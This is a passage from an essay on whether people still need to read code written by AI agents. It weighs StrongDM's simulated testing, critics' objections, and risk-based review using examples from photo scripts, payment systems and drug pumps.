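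StrongDM's AI team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, and estimates what fraction of the runs would satisfy a user. Willison (2026), who visited the team, compares this in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* to hiring outside testers, which is expensive but very effective. Agents built the imitations from public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with popular software written for the real services. Because other people wrote that software, the tests are partly independent of the agents' own assumptions.

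But a language model judges whether users would be satisfied. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this is circular, because the AI that builds the software and the AI that inspects it can share blind spots. McCarthy gives no figures for faults found after release, so it is hard to tell how well the method works. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, and Willison finds the approach much less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

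The Stanford article is more concerned with what happens after a failure. It suggests that agent-written code may well be better than human code, but warns that when it fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it. Liability would also be unclear, since the usual legal arrangements assume that somebody looked at the work. Tests and monitoring can show that something is wrong, but a team that has never read the code would have to rely on agents to find out why.

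Ward (2026) gives the strongest reply in *The last reader*, arguing that human reading was never a reliable safeguard. Serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, went unfixed for more than a decade. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs of one, but nobody found a concrete way to exploit it and the work stalled. In 2026, security researchers using AI models turned the flaws into working attacks. Ward concludes that humans should stop reading code, and that agents can quickly repair most of the flaws that slip through.

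The story is good evidence that people miss things and that AI can help experts find them, but it doesn't show that people should stop reading code. In the arithmetic above, a check that misses 40% of faults is well worth having, as long as it misses different ones from the other checks. A better argument for ending human review would be that it now adds too little to justify the time it takes. That may already be true for many changes, but it depends on how much harm the remaining faults would do.

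### Deciding how much to read

Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) replies to Houck's worry that automated review will stop knowledge from spreading through a team. Laycock says people who want to discuss alternatives should do so before anyone builds one of them, and people who want to learn how an experienced engineer thinks should work alongside one. Machines can check formatting and known security problems, Laycock says, and people would review only exceptions, such as changes that alter the basic design, cross a security boundary, or leave the team unsure.

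This answers part of the parity argument well. Someone who took part in the discussion doesn't have to recover the rejected alternatives from a diff, because they heard the team reject them. But a meeting covers only the decisions people know they are making. Meera learned about slow banks from a failed trial, after she had settled on a design. If an agent runs the trials, the people in the meeting don't learn what the trials showed unless the agent reports it. Waiting until the team feels unsure is also risky, since people are often confident about code they have misunderstood.

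Osmani, who discloses that he helps build a coding tool, thinks the amount of reading should depend on risk. Every change still needs some kind of review and a person who is responsible for the decision to release it, but that person doesn't always have to read every line. How soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. In June, Osmani had also listed two other factors: how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it.

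Here is how three programs compare:

| | Script that renames holiday photos | Shop's payment system | Pump that gives a patient a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it fails | Muddled file names | Lost money, stolen card details | Injury or death |
| Reversibility | Complete, if there is a copy | Good for wrong charges, poor for stolen details | None for an overdose |
| Isolation | One folder, if the owner restricts it | Connected to banks, orders and refunds | Few connections, but one is to the patient |
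| Expected change | None | Constant | Slow and infrequent |

Nobody needs to read the script, because its owner can run it on a copy of the photos and look at the result. But the owner has to make the copy and restrict the script to one folder, because even a short program can do a lot of damage if it has access to the whole computer.

The pump and the payment system both need close scrutiny, but in different ways. The pump's requirements will probably change slowly, so a detailed specification and a formal proof are worth the effort. People independent of the code's author should also search carefully for unexpected inputs, because a quick repair won't help a patient who has already received the wrong dose. Somebody also has to understand the pump, if only to investigate its first failure.

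The payment system needs people who can keep changing it safely more than it needs a proof, since a proof about today's refund rules may be out of date next month. The shop could leave the wording of its emails to agents, read every change to the code that moves money or stores card details, and make sure that at least two people can explain how refunds work. It could also release changes to a few customers first.

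The refund problem is fairly mild by this measure. If 200 customers each lost £4.99 before anyone complained, and the owner decided they shouldn't have, the shop would owe them £998. An owner might sensibly accept that risk instead of paying someone to read every change. The same decision would be reckless if the unnoticed problem exposed customers' card numbers.

Matching the level of review to the risk is difficult because someone has to judge the risk before anyone has read the code. Claude Code's process always requires human review for certain parts of the codebase, including billing. A similar rule at the shop would probably cover the refund file, but the agent instead changed two lines in a delivery function, and a classifier that looked only at those lines would have good reason to call them harmless. The shop would do better to have a tool list everything that uses the function,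 and to set the level of review by the riskiest item.
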